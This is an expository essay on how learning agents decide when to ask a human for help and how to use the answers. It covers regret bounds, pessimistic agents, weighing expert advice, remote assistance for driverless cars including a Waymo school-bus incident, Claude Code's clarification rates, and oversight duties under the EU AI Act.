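With a smaller ε, the robot makes milder mistakes but asks more questions, because it needs stored answers that are closer together. The table shows how the quantities grow when a single number describes each situation. It scales both that number and *L* to 1 and leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. Its settings come from a follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025).

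| Steps | Questions | Share of steps | Mistakes | Extra risk per mistake | Total extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 1% | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

The agent makes more mistakes on longer jobs, but their severity falls faster than their number rises. It also asks more questions, though on a smaller share of steps. The forestry robot would take about 2,800 hours to complete 100 million steps. If it asked a million questions in that time, it would ask about 360 an hour, while the forester in the earlier example could answer 20 an hour.

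### Earning reward as well

A robot could avoid catastrophe by never leaving the depot. The follow-up also requires the agent to earn reward, in a setting where its actions determine which states it reaches and nobody resets it.

When mistakes cannot be undone, regret has to be measured differently. Plaut and colleagues give an example called "Heaven or Hell", in which one untried action leads to high reward forever and another leads to low reward forever. They compare the agent's whole run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point. If the agent ends up in Hell while the mentor is in Heaven, the agent's regret grows with every remaining step. The older approach compares policies from the agent's current position, so it would count no regret for those steps.

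They prove that regret in this setting is at most *T* + 1 times the total extra risk from the catastrophe model. The total extra risk shrinks as *T* grows, so the regret per step approaches zero. The last column of the table also gives the approximate reward lost per step, which falls from 0.1 on the shortest job to 0.001 on the longest.

The proof splits the regret into two parts. One comes from the robot reaching different states than the forester would have, and the other from the actions it chooses in the states it reaches. The first is harder to control, because a small error at a fork can put the robot on a different hillside for the rest of the day. The proof handles this using the fact that the algorithm never observes payoffs. The algorithm's behavior can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, so its guarantee holds simultaneously for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies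 local generalization, including definitions based on where an action is likely to lead.

The follow-up is also more general, because its proof converts any suitable algorithm for ordinary learning into one that asks for help, while the earlier paper analyzed a single algorithm. According to the researchers, the new result is the first guarantee of this kind for an unlimited number of states. Earlier work with a mentor assumed a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one.

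### What the guarantee needs from the forest

The proof assumes that the algorithm can measure perfectly how similar two situations are. The algorithm doesn't need to know *L* or have an explicit description of every situation, only the distance to the nearest relevant answer. But if the robot's measure ignores wet ground, the distance between a wet fork and a dry one with the same slope is zero. The robot would then treat the forester's answer about dry clay as permission to climb wet clay, and wouldn't ask. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they call a major open problem. The detectors that missed delayed readings and the misplaced coin fell far short of that requirement.

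Adding more measurements would help the robot notice wet ground, but it would also weaken the guarantee. With *n* numbers describing each situation, the share of steps with a question shrinks only like

$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}$$

With ten numbers and 100 million steps, this is about 43%. Getting it down to 1% would take 10⁴⁴ steps. These are upper limits that ignore constants, and a forest with only a few kinds of fork might need far fewer questions. The researchers suggest that recorded examples could also reduce the number of questions. They acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs too much computation.

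The mentor also has to be available whenever the algorithm asks for help. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace her with an option to abstain, which always gives a reward of 0. Acting gives a reward of at most 1 but can lose any amount, and its value changes gradually with distance from familiar situations. They prove that an agent can have infinite expected regret if it starts by acting no matter how unfamiliar the situation is. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around what is familiar, and stops acting where the evidence shows that acting does harm. Its regret per step approaches zero if the situations keep coming from one fixed source.

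Caution has a limit too, because an agent learns nothing by abstaining. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps, each so unfamiliar that the agent can't tell whether acting will gain 1 point every time or lose 999. Always abstaining could forgo 1,000 points, but acting even once to find out could lose 999. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm does well in both cases. Abstaining also has to be safe, as it is for a robot waiting at the fork but not for one already sliding down the clay.

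Finally, the theorem guarantees only that the robot will do nearly as well as its mentor. If the forester tips the robot over once in 1,000 trips on average, her chance of completing 1,000 trips without an accident is about 37%, and the robot's may be slightly lower. When the mentor is reckless, regret as originally defined, the difference between the two chances, can be small even if the robot does much worse. If her chance of lasting the whole job is 2% and the robot's is 0.02%, the difference is under 0.02, although she is 100 times as likely to get through. At a conference in 2025, Plaut and colleagues presented a definition that compares the logarithms of the two chances, which gives a regret of 4.6 in this case. For high-stakes uses, they advise having a mentor who is almost always safe, and perhaps giving up the application if no such person exists.

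### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that uses a large collection of world-models instead of distances. The agent assigns each model a probability and updates it with experience. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β, such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case reward among those models.

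To decide whether to ask for help, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. The mentor chooses the next action if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero. Over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and the probability of asking approaches zero.

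The safety result covers disasters that nobody has thought to describe. For any event *E* that has never happened, within a broad class, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

*w*(μ) is the initial probability of the true world-model μ, and *c_E* is the ratio of a doomsday model's probability to that of the true model. The doomsday model matches the true world until *E* happens, then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can distinguish the two models before *E* happens, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps the doomsday model in its collection and avoids *E*. If *w*(μ) is 0.1 and *c_E* is 0.01, a β of 0.9999 guarantees a probability of at least 90%, while a β of 0.99 guarantees nothing.

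Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent needs its collection of world models to include the true world, and calculating with a collection broad enough to make that plausible is intractable. Their theorems also don't show how quickly its questions become rare, whereas Plaut and colleagues give rates. But the pessimistic agent doesn't depend on someone having found a measure of similarity that includes wet clay.

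A pessimistic agent is also cautious about harmless events, because the theorem applies to new kinds of success as well as new kinds of accident. If nobody has ever driven over a particular bridge, a sufficiently pessimistic robot will probably leave the first crossing to the forester, however solid the bridge is.

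## What happens after the agent asks

When the robot calls from the fork, the forester may be several kilometers away and busy. The calculation that valued her answer at 1.34 assumed that she would know which track was better and that the robot would follow her advice. In practice, she has only the request and her memory of the hillside, and the robot still has to decide what to do with her answer.

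### What a request should contain

A minimal request might read:

> Uncertainty above threshold. Is the steep track OK? Yes / No

The forester can't tell what the doubt is about. If she thinks the robot has lost its way, she may press "Yes" because the steep track does lead to the stand, and the robot will then climb the wet clay. A better request gives her the situation, the planned action and the source of the doubt:

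The agent has stopped at the fork below the stand, where it can wait safely. The steep track takes 12 minutes, with a tilt of up to 20 degrees, and the flat track takes 30 minutes, with almost no tilt. The agent plans to take the steep track but is unsure, because two of its five value estimates favor the flat track and only 2 of its 4,000 training slopes were wet. It sends a camera image and asks whether the clay will hold at 20 degrees today. If no answer arrives within 7 minutes, it will take the flat track.

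Most of this comes from methods the robot already needs for its explanations. It gets the times and the tilt from simulated trips, the split between estimates from the ensemble, and the number of wet slopes from the training records. The question takes an extra step, because five conflicting numbers don't show what is causing the disagreement. To find out, the robot could change one feature of the scene at a time and rerun all five networks. If their estimates for the steep track converge when the ground is dry, the wet ground is causing the disagreement, and the robot should ask about that.

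The camera image matters because the robot can't describe what its network ignores. A forester who notices a washed-out culvert in the image can mention it even though the robot asked only about clay.

Seeing the agent's planned action could bias the expert's answer, so the display could hide the plan until she has replied, then show it so that she can reconsider if her answer differs.

### Obeying, reusing or weighing the answer

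Suppose the expert answers, "Take the flat track." *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) calls this contextual advice, because part of its meaning depends on the situation in which it is given. General advice, such as "on wet clay, stay off slopes above 15 degrees", includes everything the agent needs to apply it.

The robot could follow her advice once and then forget it. It would never misapply the advice elsewhere, but it would keep asking her the same question.

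The robot can reuse the answer only if it knows which situations the answer covers. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) presents RAEL, a method for agents in training in which the expert can specify when the advice applies. The agent receives each state as a list of facts. After each round of training, it plays some test episodes and, if it has questions left in its budget, asks about the state where its action probabilities have the highest entropy. The expert names the preferred action and can also mark the facts that justify it. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent might ask about a state with low oxygen, two divers nearby and the submarine facing left. The expert answers "move up" and marks only the low oxygen, so the advice applies whenever oxygen is low.

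When the Seaquest agent could ask five questions, it averaged a return of 110 if the expert marked the relevant facts and 40 if the expert gave only the action. In Kangaroo, another Atari game, the agent could ask three questions, and the averages were much closer, at 55 and 51. The researchers had removed hazards such as missiles and thrown coconuts from the games. They report no spread for these averages, so the Kangaroo difference could easily be due to chance.

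The RAEL agent treats advice as a soft constraint. It follows a stored answer only with a certain probability, which can fall over time. When it does follow one, it raises the value of the advised action to at least a small margin δ above the others:

$$Q(s,a_{\text{adv}})\leftarrow\max\Bigl(Q(s,a_{\text{adv}}),\ \max_{a\neq a_{\text{adv}}}Q(s,a)+\delta\Bigr)$$

With δ = 0.1, the forester's advice would raise the flat track's value from 5.0 to 6.1. The robot would then choose the flat track, but that value would no longer be an estimate of the return, so any explanation based on the values would mislead her.

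Inflated values can also distort what the agent learns. In a version of Kangaroo without threats, the agent learned to play well on its own. When Golivand and colleagues gave it a rule in advance to go up whenever it was on a ladder, it got stuck in a loop, climbing down ladders so that it could go up them again.

A frozen robot can avoid this problem by keeping the forester's rules in a separate list that overrides the policy without changing the values. The rules still can't be too broad or too narrow. A rule about "wet ground" would keep the robot off gravel that drains well, and a rule about this one fork would rarely apply.

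Another option is to weigh her answer against the robot's own estimates. Treat the five networks again as five equally likely descriptions of the fork. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that network *i* is right once she has answered:

$$P(i\mid\text{answer})=\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid i)\,P(i)}{\sum_j P(\text{answer}\mid j)\,P(j)}$$

If the forester picks the better track 80% of the time, her answer of "flat" makes each of the two networks that favor the flat track four times as likely as each of the three that favor the steep one. The steep track's average value falls from 6.0 to 3.5, below the flat track's 4.9, so the robot takes the flat track. If she is right only 60% of the time, the averages are 5.3 for the steep track and 5.0 for the flat one, so the robot takes the steep track despite her advice. The robot's choice changes at an accuracy of about 64%, which is also the break-even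 point for always following her advice.

This calculation fails when all five networks wrongly favor the steep track. However reliable the forester is, changing the networks' weights can't make the robot choose the flat track, so it would overrule her when it most needs her help. A designer should therefore let the robot weigh advice only in familiar states. If a novelty detector triggered the request, or if the forester stepped in unasked, the robot should obey her.

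### Learning from imperfect experts

An agent that keeps learning can also learn bad behavior from a mediocre expert. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compared five ways of learning with an expert's help. The experts were control programs, not people, and the agent could consult them at every training step. The tasks were to fly a simulated aircraft in a circle, keep four connected water tanks at target levels, operate a glass furnace, and make a simulated cheetah run. Each figure is the average return of the middle half of 50 or 100 runs after a million training steps.

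| How the agent uses the expert | Aircraft | Water tanks | Furnace | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expert | −6,099 | 243.1 | 5,406 | 666.9 |
| Takes the expert's action or its own, whichever has the higher estimated value (IBRL) | 9,536 | 239.4 | 5,413 | 813.5 |
| Lets the expert start each episode, for a shrinking part of it | 9,291 | 239.0 | 5,405 | 817.5 |
| Lets the expert act for the first part of training, then acts alone | 9,651 | 237.2 | 5,409 | 773.5 |
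| Adds a limited correction to the expert's action | 3,211 | 250.4 | 5,424 | 738.8 |
| Picks between the two actions at random, favoring the one with the better cautious estimate (EDGE) | 9,409 | 242.7 | 5,416 | 751.2 |

No method was best everywhere, and the researchers identified three ways in which a method can fail.

IBRL can develop a "critic blind spot". Whenever the expert's action has the higher estimated value, the agent takes it and gets no new evidence about its own action. The estimate for its own action becomes outdated, but the agent still uses it to improve. On the water tanks, where the expert was almost as good as an agent trained alone, IBRL ended up performing slightly worse than that agent (p = 0.031). This effect did not appear on the furnace.

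An agent that can only correct the expert's action within a set limit can suffer from residual saturation, where even the largest permitted correction is too small. This happened in the aircraft task, where the controller was so poor that the agent scored 3,211 while the other four methods passed 9,000. On the tanks, the same limit helped because the agent performed at the expert's level from the start. It was also the only method in the aircraft task whose return stayed positive when the researchers added errors to the expert's actions or noise to the agent's observations at deployment.

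In warm-start buffer poisoning, a bad expert fills the store of early experience that the agent learns from. The agent that let the expert act alone at first had the best aircraft score, 9,651. When the researchers spoiled the expert's settings, that score fell to −6,590, slightly worse than with no expert. EDGE, the researchers' own method, did significantly better with the spoiled settings, but its score still fell from 9,409 to −4,745. They recommend EDGE for badly tuned experts, though on this evidence it only limits the damage.

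Berthelot and colleagues advise engineers to choose a method based on how good the expert is, whether a failure ends the attempt, and what kind of error they expect. The advice rests on four tasks, and the controllers' faults stayed the same throughout a run. A forester is probably right on most days and wrong when she is tired or looking at a poor image. The study doesn't cover experts whose errors vary in this way.

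### Showing which advice the agent followed

A person who has advised an agent may assume that it succeeded because of the advice. Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati (2022), in *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop*, want agents to correct such beliefs by showing how far they followed the advice and which parts they rejected. Their method, tested on a simulated humanoid that learns to walk, has four steps:

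1. A person sees pairs of images of the humanoid and picks the better one in each pair. The winners meet in further rounds, as in a knockout tournament, until one is left.
2. A program condenses the results into a tree, with the most preferred state at the top.
3. The tree supplies an extra reward, *F*, during training, and the agent learns how much weight, *z*, to give it in each state.
4. The program runs the same tournament again, with the agent's combined reward picking the winners, and draws a second tree.

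The combined reward is

$$\hat R(s,a)=R(s,a)+z(s)\,F(s)$$

where *R* is the reward for the task itself. If the two trees differ, the agent has not adopted all of the person's preferences.

When the advice agreed with the task's reward, the trees matched. In another test, the person preferred the humanoid to stand straight, which conflicted with the reward for walking. The agent's tree ranked bent postures above straight ones, which showed that it had rejected the advice. Without the tree, the person might have concluded that the advice had worked, because the agent still reached a nearly optimal return.

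Verma and colleagues showed the two conflicting trees to 20 people. All 20 recognized that the trees expressed different preferences, and 17 agreed that the agent's tree favored bent postures. These results are weaker than they look, partly because nobody saw a matching pair, so a person who called every pair different would have scored 100%. The researchers also told participants that the first tree favored straight postures before asking whether the second favored bent ones, which suggests the answer. Finally, the agent's tree describes the reward the agent trained on, which may not match how the agent moves.

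For a robot that has already finished training, a plain record would serve the same purpose. After a trip the display could read, "I received advice at 12 forks, followed it at 10, and overruled it at 2, where a fallen tree blocked the advised track." The forester could check this against the recorded route. Records of how the trips turned out would also help the designer estimate how often the forester is right.

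### The expert's workload and attention

A forester who takes three minutes per answer can handle 20 requests an hour, but only if they arrive evenly spaced. In the standard model of a queue, requests arrive at random and some answers take much longer than others. With λ requests an hour, the average time in minutes from request to answer is then

$$W=\frac{60}{20-\lambda}$$

| Requests an hour | Average time to an answer |
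|---|---|
| 5 | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 6 minutes |
| 15 | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 30 minutes |

At the fork, the robot could wait almost 7 minutes for an answer before calling stopped being worthwhile. Calling is therefore worthwhile on average at 10 requests an hour but not at 15, and at 20 the queue grows without limit. If a designer set the threshold so that the robot used the forester's full capacity, her answers would come too late to be useful. Several foresters sharing one queue would answer sooner, because each request would go to whoever was free.

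Companies that run driverless vehicles already employ people to answer such requests. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied that its specialists work 12-hour shifts, three or four days in a row, and leave their workstations during breaks. Tesla replied that its staff typically spend 7.5 hours of a shift at their screens and that software checks for inattention. These practices don't show how well staff stay alert. Waymo, which runs the largest of the services described here, tracks how often its staff answer correctly and how long they take, but gave no figures for either in its reply.

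An expert who only answers calls doesn't have to watch a screen all day, but she hasn't seen what led up to each call. If she then has to drive, she must also follow a moving scene on delayed video. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A vehicle travels 4.7 meters in that time at 35 miles per hour, and 1.3 meters at 10 miles per hour.

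Tesla and Waymo both limit remote control to very low speeds. Tesla's staff can take direct control only as a last resort, and at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, though it reports that nobody has used it outside training. Stopping first gives the person time to understand the scene. The forestry robot can stop at the fork, but not once it is sliding down the clay.

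### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Waymo says that its cars make the decisions. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how a car sends a specific request for information and can then use or reject the answer. Waymo had earlier compared the arrangement to "phone-a-friend", and its cars often ask multiple-choice questions, according to a company statement quoted in The Autopian's *A Lot Of The Reactions To Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention*. Aurora describes the same division of labor. If nobody answers, its truck makes a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla's staff have more authority because they can change a vehicle's path as well as advise it. The safety researcher Phil Koopman disputes Waymo's description in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that its remote staff are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators.

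Waymo reports that a car typically gets its answer within seconds. The signal takes about 150 milliseconds each way for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. That is a small part of the wait when a person needs several seconds to read a question and reply, though the senator's office treats the signal delay as a serious risk. In the meantime, the car decides for itself whether to drive or wait, and it usually resolves the question before the answer arrives.

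All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo calls the figure a trade secret, though it reports that requests per mile have fallen. Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, which together drive over 4 million miles a week. If each answer took 30 seconds and the staff did nothing else, they could give about 1.4 million answers a week, or one for every 2.8 miles. The real rate is surely lower, but the staffing figures can't show whether it is one answer per 10 miles or one per 1,000. Even a published rate wouldn't show how often the cars needed help, because they also send requests when they could confidently proceed.

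On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

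The senator's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. I think the doubt is justified when the advice answers a question that the car asked because it couldn't determine the answer itself. Such an answer is much harder for the car to reject than a suggested path where its sensors detect a cyclist, which a Waymo car rejected in one of the company's videos.

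The car could still have weighed the answer against its own estimate. Suppose, using invented figures, that it had put the chance of active signals at 60% and that remote staff answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", Bayes' rule still gives about a 7% chance that the signals are on. That is far too high when the alternative is to wait for children to board, so the car should have stayed where it was or asked a second person. The wording of the request may also have contributed. A request such as "Stop arms may be out. If you answer No, the car will pass the bus" would have made the consequence clear.

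The NTSB has not yet determined why the answer was wrong. The senator's office asks whether the person lacked a US driver's license or saw outdated images. Neither seems likely to explain the error, since the person worked in Michigan and the bus was standing still with its lights on.

These cars are only partial evidence about reinforcement learning agents. Waymo trains and tests its driving system in a simulator, where a separate "Critic" evaluates the driving (Waymo, *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*, 2025). Waymo (2026) calls realistic simulation essential for "unlocking powerful techniques like Reinforcement Learning". This suggests that reinforcement learning plays some part in the training, but it doesn't show how large that part is or whether the cars learned when to ask for help through it.

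### How often a coding agent asks

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a language model that writes and runs code for a user. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use it, which The Greek Courier reprinted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The agent worked alone for no more than about 42 minutes in 99.9% of turns, and for much less in a typical turn.

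On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to a summary on the forum of CFA UK, an association of investment professionals. *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?*, an account of the study by the software vendor Darwin AI, reports that Claude Code also asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops, gathered diagnostic information in 21%, and clarified a vague request in 13%.

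Darwin AI calls this a meaningful safety property, arguing that an agent that recognizes its own uncertainty is safer than one that doesn't. But the number of questions doesn't show whether the agent asks at the right moments. Suppose two coding agents each take 1,000 turns. Each would make a mistake on 100 of those turns if left alone, and each asks a question on 150.

| | Asks at random | Asks when likely to be wrong |
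|---|---|---|
| Mistakes it asks about | 15 | 80 |
| Mistakes it makes without asking | 85 | 20 |
| Unnecessary questions | 135 | 70 |

Both agents ask on 15% of turns, so we can't tell them apart by counting questions. Asking more on harder tasks is some evidence of good judgment, because an agent that asked at random would ask equally often on all tasks. But an agent that asked whenever its instructions were long would show the same pattern. Many of the questions may also have little to do with technical knowledge. When Claude Code offers a choice between two designs, it may be confident that both would work but not know which one the user prefers.

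Users' interruptions are also a poor measure. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%. Experienced users interrupt more often, but people who have stopped reviewing each action will miss some mistakes, so a low rate of interruptions doesn't mean that few were needed. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context. In some of those cases, the agent probably should have asked for it.

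Researchers could measure calibration directly by recording when the agent asks for help in a test environment, withholding the answer and letting it continue. If its questions are well timed, it should fail much more often on those turns than on the others. Researchers could test the forestry robot the same way in a simulator, by letting it drive on at every fork where it would have called the forester.

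### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act sets rules for both mechanisms in systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret their output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, overruling it and stopping it. Article 26 requires the organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

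These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already need safety approval (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Road vehicles come mainly under separate EU approval rules.

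Article 86 of the Act gives a right to an explanation only to people whom a decision affects legally or in a similarly serious way, and only when the decision relies on a high-risk system. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses the Act lists. These people can ask the organization to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An operator who wants to know why a robot turned uphill would have to rely on Articles 13 and 14 instead, if the robot counts as high-risk. Neither article specifically requires an agent to ask for help. A robot that never called the forester could in principle satisfy Article 14 if she could understand its limits, overrule it and stop it in time.
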